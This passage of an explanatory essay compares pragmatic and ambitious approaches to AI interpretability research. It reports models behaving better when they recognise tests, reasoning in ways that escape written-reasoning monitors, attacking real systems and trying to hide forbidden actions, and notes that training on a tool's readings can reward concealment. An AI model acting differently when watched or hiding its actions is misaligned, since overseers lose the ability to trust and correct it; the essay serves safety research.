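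Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

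That direction is an excellent variable by the standard of usefulness, whether or not it is one of the model's own variables. But usefulness can also fail to distinguish between candidates. Nanda and colleagues report that several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, yet did not bring back the bad behaviour. A researcher who had measured only what the model mentioned would have rated them all equally good. The team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a test by catching only models that write down their intention to lie, and then miss a model that does not write it down.

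A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors that use it, though not well enough for these to be the main line of defence.

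Lindsey puts more weight on urgency than the DeepMind team. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did these things, and they can often find out without a full list of its variables.

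### The case for completeness

Neither team says that complete decomposition is worthless. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several, to be judged by results like any other. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the bet. It argues that if you fix a program by changing settings until it works, you can't tell when the fix will stop working. Knowing why it works gives you a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. This matters for AI because future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones.

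The essay also argues that progress in the ambitious programme can be measured. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from a written explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance remains. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter. Weight-sparse models have made circuits far simpler, but a random neuron in such a model is still much harder to interpret than the neurons in the published circuits.

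Partial tools can reveal a hidden motive, but finding nothing doesn't show that a model has none, a limitation that matters most for safety. Labelling neurons one at a time has the same limitation, because a neuron that looks harmless can become dangerous in combination with another, as in Nanda's example. One commenter on the essay adds that training a model on an incomplete tool's readings rewards the model for hiding what the tool detects. Better understanding might help researchers correct the cause instead.

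Another commenter argues that the ambitious programme cannot meet the demand for completeness. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer, which the commenter considers unattainable. The commenter thinks that people who settle for strong but fallible arguments differ little from the pragmatists. Compact proofs do account for whatever an explanation misses, by assuming the worst about it, but this assumption weakens what can be proved even about a one-layer network.
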